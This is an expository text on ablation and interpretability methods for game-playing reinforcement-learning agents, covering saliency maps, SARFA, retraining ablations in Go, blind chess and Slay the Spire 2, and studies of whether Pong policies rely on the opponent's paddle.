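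Suppose a position has two moves, and an ablation cuts the probability of the right one from 60% to 10%. The raw network now plays the mistake. A search that starts with Q at 0 for both moves also tries the mistake first, but each try lowers that move's score. After eight tries the two moves are level, because 0.9/(1 + 8) equals 0.1/(1 + 0). If those tries turn out badly, the search switches sooner. A search with several hundred tries will probably play the right move, and a comparison of game results would show little or no loss, even though this position counts as changed in C for the raw network.

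Search can correct the policy's mistake only if Q is roughly right. If the value network has lost the feature as well, the search may score both moves wrongly and leave the mistake in place. Search also fails when the consequences of the mistake appear only beyond its depth. The effect of an ablation can therefore vary with the number of tries per move, and a null result for a program with search is weak evidence about its raw network. To separate the network's dependence on the feature from the effect of search, a researcher can run the same ablation at several search sizes, including none.

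Search can also make an effect larger. Removing a feature only from the value network leaves the raw policy's moves unchanged, because the policy network does not use the value estimate. In the full program, which searches, the same ablation changes the action values (Q) and may change the move.

### Saliency maps and the SARFA corrections

A *saliency map* shows the results of many small ablations in one position. The usual procedure is to alter one part of the input, run the program again, score the change in output, and restore that part before altering the next. The map colours each part by its score. For Atari games, Greydanus and colleagues blurred small patches of the screen and used two scores, ½|π(s) − π(s′)|² for the policy and ½(V(s) − V(s′))² for the value, where s′ is the altered screen. Iyer and colleagues masked whole objects and measured the fall in the estimated value of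 the chosen move, Q(s, â) − Q(s′, â).

The last of these scores mixes the value of the position with the value of the action. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that each output of a network that estimates Q encodes both. In chess, removing White's queen lowers the value of nearly every white move, so the queen looks important for all of them.

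*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) proposes a score called SARFA that tries to correct this. Its example is a position in which White's bishop goes to b6 and traps a rook and a queen. White's queen has no part in the tactic, but the older scores mark it as important. The older scores also mark a black pawn on c6, because removing it makes a different bishop move more attractive.

The correction for the queen is *specificity*. It converts the Q values into shares that add up to 1,

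P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ exp Q(s, a),

and takes the fall in the chosen move's share, Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â). If every move loses the same amount, Δp is 0. The correction for the pawn is *relevance*. It computes such shares among the other moves only, takes the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between those shares after and before the removal, and sets K = 1/(1 + D). K is 1 if the other moves keep their relative values and approaches 0 as they change. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two,

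S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp),

which is low if either part is low.

An invented example shows what the formula does. Let the chosen move and its two rivals have Q values of 2, 1 and 0.

| Piece removed | Q values afterwards | Fall in the chosen move's Q | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | −7, −8, −9 | 9 | 0 |
| Knight | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Pawn | 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 0.48 |

SARFA handles the queen correctly. The pawn still gets a substantial score, though lower than the 0.59 it would get if K were 1. It is debatable whether the pawn should get a low score, because without it the program would play the third move instead. By the ordinary measure of behaviour, then, the choice depends on the pawn. SARFA comes closer to measuring which pieces make the move good than which pieces the decision depends on, and an ablation study is normally meant to identify the latter.

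The evidence for SARFA in chess comes mainly from tests with human players. Puri and colleagues asked 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000 to solve 15 puzzles, with or without a saliency map.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

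The paper's text describes the maps of Iyer and colleagues as marginally better than no map, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. In a separate test, three experts rated above 2200 marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, each with a single correct move. SARFA's scores matched the majority of the experts more closely than the older scores did.

Both tests show that SARFA picks out pieces that people find useful, but not that the program relies on them, because it could find the correct move using different information than the experts did. The chess program was Stockfish, a conventional engine with a deep search, so these maps show how a whole searching program responds when a piece is removed, not what a policy network uses. Puri and colleagues list further limits in the published version. The method can't score an empty square, though an open file may be the reason for a move.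 It can create illegal positions, and they had to forbid it from removing the kings. It also removes one piece at a time, so it can miss pieces that matter only in combination.

### Testing the claims by changing the game

People usually treat a saliency map as more than a list of the pixels a program's output is sensitive to. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about Atari programs from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the program's behaviour. One was that a racing program recognised the time of day from the background colour and prepared for a new race. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence.

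Atrey and colleagues then tested three such claims. They trained one program on Breakout and another on Amidar. Toybox, a rebuilt version of the games, let them edit the game itself instead of blurring parts of the screen. They reasoned that if a map shows that a program has learned a concept, the map should also highlight that concept when it appears elsewhere.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. A well-known claim is that trained programs learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim at it, and the saliency map showed strong saliency at the tunnel. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the saliency weakened in one direction and grew in the other, and shifting the ball and paddle too did not restore the original pattern. This is good evidence against the claim that the program aims at tunnels in general, but weaker evidence about whether it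 aims at the tunnel it normally digs. A policy may have learned to aim at one place on the screen, and its training would not have prepared it for the same gap elsewhere.

In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. One possible reason is that the game always runs the same way, so the program could use the score to track its progress along a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues altered the display in four ways: resetting it to 0 every few steps, setting it to random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3000. Over 50 runs of 1,000 steps each, the reward changed under all four, usually because the player died early, but the score's saliency hardly changed. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and all but one were statistically insignificant.

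The map correctly showed that the program relied on the score, which a good player of Amidar can surely ignore. It did not show how much altering the score would hurt the program's performance, or which alterations would hurt it. Some of the harm may also occur because the altered scores are strange, as with a countdown from 3000.

The last claim was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach, because the program has learned to avoid them. Atrey and colleagues report no correlation between distance and saliency in 1,000 frames of ordinary play, but their figures are a little less clear. For one of the five enemies the correlation was −0.275, which is weak but very unlikely to be chance, and in the direction we would expect if the claim were true. The intervention is more convincing evidence against the claim, because when they moved the enemies closer or further away themselves,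 the correlations were all between −0.063 and 0.039.

They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can't confirm them. Later work has tested the maps in more detail without overturning that conclusion. Huber and colleagues compared five perturbation methods on four Atari games, checking whether each map depends on what the network has learned and whether degrading the inputs marked as important affects the network's output. These checks can show that a map is faithful to the network, but people can still draw the wrong explanation from a faithful map, such as that a program is aiming at tunnels.

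According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers still use saliency maps for game-playing programs mostly to explore, and rarely test their interpretations by experiment. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) says that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps in only one case, in which they had planted the important feature themselves. The paper proposes the Atari console as a test bed for explanation methods because its workings are fully known, so researchers can check explanations against them.

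## Training again without the feature

In a *retraining ablation*, the researcher trains a policy that never receives the feature, or that stops receiving it partway through training, and compares it with a control policy trained the same way with all the features. This comparison measures the feature's training value, whereas saliency maps and edited games test a policy that has already learned to play with the feature. A retraining ablation takes far more computation than a play-time ablation, because each feature needs at least one more training run, and it provides little information about how the original policy used the feature.

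### What the comparison measures

Let F be the full set of features, f the one to remove and b the training budget, counted in positions, games or hours. The training value of f at that budget is

V(f, b) = E[G | F, b] − E[G | F without f, b],

where G is again the result of a game. The average E now runs over training runs as well as games. Two runs of the same procedure start from different random numbers and end with different policies, so one run with the feature and one without can differ even if the feature has no value. The play-time effect Δ avoids this problem because it concerns a single fixed policy.

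The formula doesn't include the original policy. In the coin game, a player retrained without the arrow can follow the lamp instead, so V is 0 even though Policy A reads only the arrow. Removing both signals shows that they have value together, but it doesn't show which one A or S reads.

A drop in performance after retraining without a feature also does not prove that the original policy relied on it. In Jong and Stone's two-move game, the variable Y has a training value of 1 for Q-learning, although the policy it helps the learner find does not need it.

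### The image-classification origin

The main argument for retraining comes from image classification. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency methods pick out the pixels that matter. (This is Sara Hooker, not the Hooker who argued against permutation.) Their test, called ROAR for "remove and retrain", replaces the supposedly important pixels with the average colour in both the training and test images. It then trains a new network from random starting weights and measures how far accuracy falls. They trained five networks for each setting to average out random variation between runs.

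Their most useful result for ablation in general came from removing pixels at random. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their network classified 76.68% of intact images correctly. When they replaced 90% of the pixels and did not retrain, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A network trained on such images reached 63.53%, so the remaining tenth of the pixels still held enough information for a much better score. Most of the drop to 0.5% therefore happened because the altered images were unlike those the first network had trained on.

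Hooker and colleagues explain that a replacement value carries no information only if the network has learned to treat it that way. For example, if a chess policy's white-knight plane was zero in every training position, the zeros no longer mean that White has no knights. The network must then infer where the knights are from its other inputs or choose moves without that information.

A smaller demonstration used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the answer. The 12 useless features were removed first. A model that was not retrained lost accuracy quickly, while retrained models lost none until removal reached the informative features.

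Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the original network very likely used the removed inputs. If accuracy doesn't fall, the removed inputs may have been useless, or other inputs may have carried the same information. Inferring use from a fall in accuracy is reasonable for image classifiers, which receive the correct answer to every training example. The inference is weaker for a policy that learns from rewards, because it may need a feature to discover good moves but not to play them afterward, as with Y.

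### Where training starts and when it stops

Training from scratch gives the cleanest measure of training value, because the network never learns to depend on the feature, but it also takes the most computation. It takes less to copy a *checkpoint*, a saved state of a partly trained network, and continue training one copy with the feature and one without. Both copies need the same amount of further training, because extra training for the ablated copy could hide the effect of losing the feature.

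Continuing from a checkpoint tests only how well that network adapts to losing the feature. The network starts with weights tuned for the feature. Training procedures also often make smaller weight updates as training goes on, so a late checkpoint may adapt slowly. If the ablated copy is still behind at the end, it may need either the feature or more training time.

The first measurement after the split, before any further training, is a play-time ablation. If a researcher records the whole curve, the drop at the start shows how the finished network responds to the changed input, and the recovery shows how much of that drop the network can make up by learning.

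The training budget also matters when training from scratch. Suppose a chess policy without a certain input plane needs twice as many games to reach any given strength, but both versions end up equally strong. V is then positive early in training and 0 at the end. A study can report the gap in strength at a fixed budget or the extra training needed to reach a fixed strength. Neither figure predicts the gap between fully trained policies.

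Removing a feature may also change the training data. In imitation learning, both networks learn from the same recorded games. In self-play, the ablated program generates its own games, so it practises on different positions against an opponent that also lacks the feature. Any drop in performance then reflects both the missing information and the different practice.

### Two results from Go

Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, trained networks to predict the moves of professional players. They left out one design choice at a time and retrained a medium-sized network, which took about a day each time. Some of these choices were input features. One input plane marked points forbidden by the ko rule, which bars recreating the previous position. Another group of planes gave each stone's *liberties*, the empty points an opponent would have to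 fill to capture it. Others concerned the training or the network, such as ignoring illegal moves during training or forcing the network to give mirrored answers to mirrored boards.

| Left out | Expert's move predicted | Average rank of expert's move | Average probability of expert's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.77% | 7.50 | 0.0866 |
| Ko plane | 36.55% | 7.59 | 0.0853 |
| Edge plane | 36.81% | 7.64 | 0.0850 |
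| Ignoring illegal moves in training | 36.31% | 7.66 | 0.0843 |
| Liberties | 35.65% | 7.89 | 0.0811 |
| Mirror symmetry | 34.95% | 8.32 | 0.0760 |

The edge plane shows how the choice of measure affects the conclusion. These networks process the board in small square windows, which extend past the border when they are centred near it. The encoding uses zeros both for the area outside the board and for empty points, so the first layer can't distinguish the edge from open space. The edge plane fixes this by marking the points outside the board.

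Without the edge plane, accuracy was 36.81% instead of 36.77%. The test set had about 1.3 million positions, so this difference is about as large as the sampling error, and by this measure the plane has no effect. But the expert's move fell from an average rank of 7.50 to 7.64 in the network's list, and its average probability fell too. Accuracy depends only on the network's first choice, so it stays the same when the expert's move drops from third place to fifth. Clark and Storkey don't report repeating the training, so the change of 0.14 in rank may also be due to chance.

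The ko plane shows how an average can hide a large effect on a few positions. Only 2.4% of the moves in the professional games were played with a ko restriction on the board. If the whole loss of 0.22 percentage points came from those positions, accuracy on them fell by about 9 points.

Clark and Storkey chose not to give their networks the previous moves. They cite a 2008 network by Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair whose accuracy fell from 34.6% to 21.8% without them. Professionals often reply close to the last move, so the history helps a network predict them. Clark and Storkey feared that a network would learn this habit instead of how to judge the position, and would then play badly against opponents weaker than professionals. Their medium-sized network, without the history, beat the program GNU Go in about 70% of games. This fits their argument but doesn't test it, because they trained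 no matching network with the history. The case still shows why the target matters, since a feature can have a large training value for predicting experts and a small or negative one for winning games.

In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2020) tested how removing Go-specific inputs affected the playing strength of KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns by self-play. Wu trained a version without these inputs for about two days, keeping only the stones, the recent moves and the rules. The removed inputs were liberties, *ladders* (captures by an unbroken series of threats), territory that is safe even if its owner always passes, and a number that combines board size with the points given to the second player. The network could in principle work all of these out from the remaining inputs.

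With the same amount of self-play computation, this version reached 1168 Elo, against 1329 for the main run. The 161-point gap corresponds to an expected score of about 72% for the main run. The ablated version needed 1.55 times as much training as the main run to reach 1168. This factor applies only at that rating, so it doesn't imply that the ablated version would reach 1329 after 1.55 times two days.

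The comparison can't show which input mattered, because Wu removed all of them together, along with two rules about the end of the game. One rule bans moves inside safe territory after several passes in a row, and the other slightly favours passing when playing on would not change the score. Wu describes both as minor, but they slightly speed up the end of each game, so part of the loss in efficiency may come from removing them. The ratings also come from games played with search, so they measure the whole program rather than the network's policy alone.

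Wu ran similar tests of other parts of KataGo, and several helped more later in training than at the start. The gap after two days is therefore a poor guide to the gap after the full 19-day run, which could be larger or smaller.

### 104 retrainings in reconnaissance blind chess

Reconnaissance blind chess is a form of chess in which the players cannot see each other's pieces. At the start of each turn, a player looks at one 3×3 patch of the board and then moves. Clark (2021), in *Deep Synoptic Monte Carlo Planning in Reconnaissance Blind Chess*, describes Penumbra, which won the official 2020 competition against 33 other programs. (Gregory Clark is not the Clark of the Go study.)

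Penumbra tracks the positions that fit everything it has observed and summarises up to 128 of them in 104 input planes. For example, the "possibly opposing knights" plane marks every square that holds an enemy knight in at least one of these positions. The matching "definitely" plane marks the squares that hold one in all of them.

Clark gave each plane a saliency score, which measures how strongly the network's output responds to a tiny change in the plane's values. The score is the average size of the gradient over test positions throughout training and over five training runs. He also trained the network 104 more times, leaving out a different plane each time, and recorded the average change in how accurately its policy outputs predicted the players' recorded actions. A negative change is a loss of accuracy. The table gives some of the results from Clark's *Appendix for Deep Synoptic Monte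 Carlo Planning in Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (2021). A saliency rank of 1 is the highest.

| Input plane | Saliency rank | Change in accuracy after retraining (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the turn (look or move) | 1 | −0.19 |
| Last opposing capture | 2 | −0.08 |
| Possibly safe opposing king | 3 | +0.07 |
| Squares without an own piece | 9 | −0.29 |
| Previous "definitely no opposing piece" | 29 | −0.30 |
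| East side of the board (constant) | 35 | +0.27 |
| West side of the board (constant) | 44 | 0.00 |
| Squares a knight's move from own king | 79 | +0.31 |
| Possibly attackable by opposing rooks | 104 | +0.20 |

The plane for the opponent's last capture ranks second in saliency, but removing it lowered accuracy by only 0.08 percentage points. Networks trained with this plane respond to it strongly, but a network trained without it predicts moves almost equally well, perhaps by using other planes. For instance, the capturing piece must stand on the marked square, so the plane for squares that may be free of opposing pieces is blank there. Clark notes that many planes are near-duplicates, and that removing one may make the network depend more on another.

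The other explanation is noise, which we can estimate from ten of the planes. These planes are the same in every position and mark fixed areas, such as the east side, the a-file or the dark squares, to help the network locate itself on the board. Removing one changed accuracy by between −0.08 and +0.27 points. In three pairs (east and west, north and south, dark and light), each plane is the exact reverse of the other. Removing either should have almost the same effect, since the other remains, yet the results within the pairs differ by 0.27, 0.35 and 0.20 points.

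By this standard, a change of −0.08 is indistinguishable from zero, and so are most of the other changes. Accuracy rose in 59 of the 104 retrainings and fell in 42. The changes have a standard deviation of 0.13 points for the 94 ordinary planes and 0.14 for the ten constant ones. The largest loss, 0.30 points, is smaller than the gap between the results for north and south. With a single run per plane, Clark could have detected a plane whose removal lowered accuracy by a whole percentage point, but not effects as small as those in the table.

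Saliency is weakly correlated with the change in accuracy (−0.208), so removing planes with higher saliency tended to lower accuracy slightly more. If the planes were independent, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about once in 30 times. But saliency accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the retraining results. Clark suggests that high-saliency planes are likely to be the most important and that designers might consider removing low-saliency ones. The retraining results only slightly support judging any single plane this way, though they also give no reason to expect much harm from removing one.

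### AlphaDefect and the identities of cards

A much larger effect appears in *Slay the Spire 2*, a single-player card game. The player builds a deck while fighting through three acts, and wins by beating the two final bosses. *AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate network for each playable character by reinforcement learning. At the highest standard difficulty, these networks win 62–77% of runs without search, while human players of all skill levels won 11–20% of the runs they uploaded.

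The encoding describes every card, enemy and relic (an item with a permanent effect) in its own record. Each record includes an identity number, which the network converts into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that it learns during training. The identity number also selects a row of facts from the game's data, such as a card's cost and type. The encoding also contains consequences that the game engine calculates from public information, such as the damage a card would do after all modifiers and the health the player would lose by ending the turn now.

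Chen and colleagues tested these inputs on the network for one character, the Ironclad. They took a checkpoint after 0.60 billion decisions, when the network was winning about a third of its runs, and continued training in four branches:

- The control continued unchanged.
- One branch received the same "unknown" identity for every card, relic, enemy, potion and similar item. This also removed the differences between their rows of facts. The numerical features and the structure of the records stayed.
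- One branch received zeros in place of the engine's calculated consequences, but still saw what the enemies intended to do.
- One branch kept all its inputs but played only full runs, without the separate practice fights that normally make up part of the training. This tests the training method, not a feature.

They evaluated every branch at 0.68 and 0.74 billion decisions on the same 1,000 new seeds. A seed fixes the game's random events for a given series of actions, so every branch started from the same conditions and the results can be compared run by run.

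| Branch | Wins at 0.68 billion | Wins at 0.74 billion | Difference from control at 0.74 billion (95% interval) | Runs reaching Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 47.9% | 57.3% | | 85.4% |
| No identities | 0.0% | 0.0% | −57.3 (−60.4 to −54.2) | 31.0% |
| No calculated consequences | 43.0% | 49.0% | −8.3 (−12.0 to −4.6) | 82.1% |
| No practice fights | 50.8% | 58.1% | +0.8 (−3.0 to +4.6) | 86.3% |

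Without identities, the network won none of its test runs and none of the 86,400 runs that Chen and colleagues played to monitor its training. It did learn to survive longer, but reached the third act in only 31% of test runs.

A network might still be able to learn to win without identities. After 0.14 billion decisions without them, the branch reached the third act in 28% of its monitoring runs. The original network, which had identities and started from scratch, reached it in 57% after its first 0.14 billion decisions. The comparison is unfair to the branch, because it started from a network that depended on identities and trained with the smaller corrections used late in training. Chen and colleagues conclude that this network can't play without identities, but that the experiment doesn't show how long a new one would take to learn.

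The branch without calculated consequences at first lost almost every run, then recovered to within 8.3 percentage points of the control's win rate. The early collapse is in effect the result of a play-time ablation that replaces the calculated values with zero. Zero is false information here because it means that an attack does no damage, or that ending the turn loses no health. With further training, the network could learn to ignore the zeros and estimate some of the consequences from its other inputs. The branch reached the third act nearly as often as the control, so most of the remaining gap arose in that act.

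The eventual size of the loss is hard to estimate because both branches were still improving. The gap was 4.9 points at the first reading and 8.3 at the second. The uncertainty is too large to show that the gap was growing, but there is no sign that it was about to close.

### A misleading average and an accident

Chen and colleagues had planned to compare different versions of the networks, which would have given a much more dramatic result. Like many researchers, they keep a running average of a network's weights, because a network often plays better with the average than with the latest weights. After each update, the new average is 0.999 times the old average plus 0.001 times the latest weights. After n updates, the share of the average that comes from before the split is therefore 0.999ⁿ, which is still a third after about 1,100 updates.

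For the branch without calculated consequences, this average mixed weights from before and after the inputs changed. Its win rate was 35.3 points below that of the control's average at the first reading and 19.4 points below at the second. The latest weights gave gaps of 4.9 and 8.3 points, a moderate loss that wasn't shrinking. Chen and colleagues switched to the latest weights after they had seen the averaged results. Such a change is normally a reason for suspicion, but their explanation is convincing because the gap between the averaged weights shrank as the share of old weights fell, and the monitoring runs, which used the latest weights throughout, agree with the smaller figures.

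A packaging fault caused another ablation. It set the card and relic embeddings to zero when the released game loaded the network for a different character, the Regent. That network won 11 of 28 runs (39%) before the team found the fault, and the corrected network won 117 of 151 (77%). The comparison was unplanned and the runs used different seeds, but the difference is too large to be due to chance alone.

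The Regent's network won 39% of its runs with no chance to adapt, while the retrained Ironclad branch won none. These results can't be used to compare play-time ablation with retraining, because the characters differ and the fault removed less than the planned ablation did. The fault affected only the embeddings of cards and relics. The planned ablation also hid the identities of enemies, potions and powers, and the rows of facts that go with all these identities. If the Regent's network still had those rows, it could tell many cards apart by their cost, type and effects.

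Chen and colleagues state the main limits of their planned tests. They trained each branch once, for one character, and on one of two machines. The intervals in the table cover variation between seeds but not between training runs. That matters little for a fall from 57.3% to zero, but more for a gap of 8.3 points. They also say the tests show how heavily the network relies on this information, not that their way of encoding it is the best. For the consequences, the collapse straight after the split is the evidence of reliance, and the 8.3 points measure the loss the network did not recover in the further training it received.

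### When the policy improves without the feature

A policy can also come out stronger after retraining without a feature. The useless variables that Senapati and Hanna added to their movement tasks made policies worse, and their linear model shows how this can happen even with unlimited data. The model has to learn Y = mX + c, where X averages zero. It also receives D, an irrelevant number between 0 and 1. It predicts w₀ + w₁X + w₂D, and each training step of size α changes two of the weights as follows:

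w₀ ← w₀ − α(w₀ + w₂/2 − c)

w₂ ← w₂ − α(w₀/2 + w₂/3 − c/2).

The correct weights are w₀ = c and w₂ = 0. Because D averages ½, a positive w₂ can stand in for part of the constant c, so training first gives D some weight and then has to remove it. The error in w₀ shrinks by a fraction α at every step without D, but with D the slowest part of the error shrinks by only about 0.066α, which is 15 times slower. Training still reaches the correct weights eventually, so removing D improves the result only if training stops early.

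Senapati and Hanna's remedy is a learned input mask. The network multiplies each input by a number between 0 and 1, which starts at ½ and is learned from the reward alone, along with the other weights. The mask is the same in every state. It brought performance close to that of policies given only the useful inputs. In one task, where a simulated arm reaches for a target, nearly all the mask values ended close to 0 or 1. In a harder swimming task they stayed in between, though they were still generally higher for useful inputs than for useless ones.

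Reading the mask would take much less compute than retraining 104 times, but a low value only suggests that an input is unimportant. In the linear model, the output depends on each input's mask value multiplied by its weight, so a large weight can make up for a small mask value. A fixed mask also can't represent a feature that matters only in some positions, such as the right to castle. These tasks are continuous control, in which a program steers a simulated body, so how well the mask works on the encoding of a game is still unknown.

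If a game program gets stronger after retraining without an input plane, the plane may have been useless and slowed the learning down. Or the plane may be relevant to the game but hard for this learner to use well, like X1 and X2 in Kohavi and John's example. With one run per plane, as in Penumbra, many such gains will be due to chance. Repeating both training runs with new random seeds shows whether the gain is real. If the plane only delayed learning, the gain should shrink towards zero when both versions are trained for longer.

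## The opponent's paddle in Pong: one feature, several tests

Researchers have used saliency maps, edits to the game and retraining to study whether the position of the opponent's paddle matters in the Atari game Pong. Some trained policies lose almost every point when the paddle disappears, while others win without ever having seen it. Both results can be true because a policy can learn to rely on the paddle even if it isn't needed to win.

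### A paddle that follows the ball

In Pong, the player moves a paddle up and down on the right side of the screen, and the computer moves one on the left. When one side misses the ball, the other scores a point, and the first to reach 21 wins. Researchers report the player's points minus the computer's, so scores range from −21 to 21. A player that moves at random gets about −20.7. Most of the policies described here receive the last four frames of the screen in black and white, since a single frame shows where the ball is but not where it is heading.

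The built-in opponent moves its paddle up or down towards the ball's height, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a Pearson correlation of 99.6% between the two heights, recorded every ten frames over 100,000 frames of play by a random player. A correlation of 100% would mean that the points lie exactly on a straight line.

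The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation of 0.996, so predicting the ball's height from the paddle's leaves a typical error of √(1 − 0.996²), or about 9%, of the standard deviation of the ball's height. If the ball is equally likely to be at any height on a court about 156 pixels tall, the error is about 4 pixels, compared with 16 pixels for the height of the player's paddle. A policy could therefore keep its paddle level with the ball fairly well by copying the opponent and ignoring the ball. The correlation is probably lower in a strong policy's games, at least just before the policy scores, because it wins points by sending the ball where the opponent's paddle is too slow to follow.

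The paddle also shows where the opponent is, which could help the player decide where to aim. So a policy may use this feature to catch the ball, to aim its shots, or both.

### Two saliency maps that disagree

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, studied a policy that beat the built-in opponent in more than 95% of games, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. From watching it play, they first thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. Their saliency maps suggested instead that, while the ball was approaching, the policy's output depended on little besides its own paddle, and hardly at all on the ball. After the kill shot, the saliency centred on the ball.

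Their explanation is that the ball and the opponent move in a completely predictable way, so the policy needs little information from any one frame. They concluded that it had learned a precise series of actions that works against this opponent and might fail against others.

The map is weak evidence that the policy ignored the ball. The blurring affects only the current frame, and this policy's network has a memory, so it could work out the ball's position from the frames just before. The opponent's paddle also shows roughly where the ball is. Blurring either one leaves the other visible, so both could score low even if the policy needs one of them, as with the arrow and the lamp in the coin game. After the kill shot, the ball's saliency can be high even though the policy's response to it has no effect on the result, because by then neither paddle can affect the point.

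Delfosse and colleagues made similar maps for policies trained with PPO and DQN, two standard reinforcement-learning methods. These maps highlighted all three moving objects: both paddles and the ball. A map would look much the same whether the policy used the opponent's paddle for aiming or for locating the ball. The natural reading is that the policy watches the ball to catch it and the opponent to aim past it, but a policy that copies the opponent's height would also respond to the opponent's paddle.

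The idea that policies copy the opponent came from SCoBots, programs introduced in the same study that receive a list of objects and relations, such as the distance between two objects, instead of a picture. Delfosse and colleagues trained a small network on these inputs and converted it into a human-readable decision tree. In the Pong position they examined, the tree's move depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. They suggest that the opponent's paddle was a more reliable signal than the ball because the ball flickers on screen. One position can't show how the tree plays in general, but it gave them a specific hypothesis to test.

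### Hiding the opponent

Delfosse and colleagues made a version of Pong in which the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. They ran policies trained on the normal game on this version without further training. In the normal game, the picture-based PPO policies scored 16.4 on average and the SCoBots 17.2. With the opponent hidden, both fell to the level of random play, and DQN policies showed similar drops.

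The picture-based policy could no longer return the ball, even though the ball was still visible. A policy that used the opponent's position only for aiming should still return the ball. It might take longer to win a point, but it would not lose nearly all of them.

The result is hard to reconcile with the reassuring interpretation of the saliency maps, but it is consistent with the maps themselves, which correctly showed that the output responds to the opponent's paddle. The result does not show that a policy must see the paddle to win, because these policies had no chance to learn without it.

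### Winning without seeing the opponent

Delfosse and colleagues also trained SCoBots with the opponent removed from the list of objects. These agents scored 17.5, against 17.2 for SCoBots trained with the full list, and they could play the version with the invisible opponent. They won by hitting the ball at steep angles, which made it hard for the opponent to reach.

This retraining test does not isolate one feature, because the version without the opponent also lost several other inputs, including colours and the speed relation, and a few redundant actions. Those changes may have made learning easier and so hidden a small loss in score. A loss of one point would be hard to see anyway, since each version had only three training runs, with a spread of nearly two points. But the scores clearly show that a policy can learn to win without the opponent's position.

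Mingxuan Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed considerably more. They chose what to hide using saliency maps, which showed a strong policy responding constantly to the opponent's paddle and the score. In their version of Pong, a mask covers the left side of the board and the area at the top, hiding the opponent, the score, and the ball whenever it is in the covered area. The learner sees only what happens near its own paddle.

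Four learners trained for a million steps each, with five runs per learner. One was an ordinary DQN that played the masked game itself. The other three learned from games played by the strong policy, which received the whole screen as input and scored 20.8.

| Learner | Source of training games | Score with the mask |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Its own play | −20.8 |
| DQN | Strong policy's games | −20.8 |
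| DQN with memory | Strong policy's games | −20.4 |
| Causal-DQN | Strong policy's games | 21.0 |

Causal-DQN, the method the paper proposes, deals with a problem that arises when the teacher sees more than the learner. The strong policy tends to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner and can't get back. A learner that can't see the opponent would conclude that shots to the centre usually win. Causal-DQN counters this by being pessimistic about moves the teacher did not make. For each recorded position, it adjusts its estimated value of every possible move x towards the target

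w(x) = y + γ max Q(s′, x′) if the teacher played x,

w(x) = a + γ min max Q(s*, x′) if it did not.

Here y is the reward the teacher received, s′ is the position that followed, and a is the lowest reward the game can give. The maximum is over the next move x′, and the minimum is over possible next positions s*. The program estimates this minimum from a random sample. If the teacher rarely makes a move in positions that look alike to the learner, that move therefore gets a low value, even if it won every time. The resulting policy concentrated on the ball and its own paddle, and learned to place the ball in corners that the opponent could not reach.

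The policy scored 21.0, the maximum, so it does not need to see the opponent's paddle to play perfectly against this opponent. The result is stronger because the policy also could not see the ball for half of its flight.

The experiment is weaker evidence about whether the paddle matters for training. Causal-DQN's input never included the opponent, but it learned from the games of a policy whose input did, so information about the opponent helped to produce its training data. The ordinary DQN's failure doesn't show that learning requires the paddle either. Li and colleagues report that a DQN playing the masked games itself usually starts to improve after about three million steps, three times the length of these runs. Measuring the mask's effect on learning would also require training the same DQN for a million steps on the full screen.

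All of this applies only to the built-in opponent, whose movements follow from the ball's. If an opponent moved more independently, its position could matter for aiming. He, Rammohan and colleagues (2022), in *Does DQN really learn?*, trained DQN policies against earlier versions of themselves, and the later ones beat a standard DQN policy by about 20 points. They also used the activity in each network's last layer to predict where the ball would arrive. A linear formula explained 41% of the variation for the standard policy, and 55% and 57% for policies from two kinds of self-play. This fits the idea that training against the built-in opponent teaches a policy less about the ball's path than self-play does, though it doesn't show what the standard policy used instead.

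### Missing information or an unfamiliar picture?

Some policies won without the paddle, while others collapsed when it was removed. Before concluding that the second group relied on the paddle, we have to rule out the possibility that they played badly only because a Pong screen with no left paddle is outside their training distribution.

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, give evidence for taking this explanation seriously. The paper introduces HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 Atari games modified by overwriting values in a game's memory while it runs. Some modifications change only colours. When the paddle and ball in Breakout turned red, a PPO policy's score fell from 391 to 4, although everything moved as before. Turning the bricks red did no harm. In Boxing, recolouring the player's own figure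 reduced the PPO policy's score from 99 to −1. Picture-based policies can evidently collapse after an edit that removes no useful information, so the collapse with an invisible opponent is not enough to show that a policy relies on the opponent's paddle.

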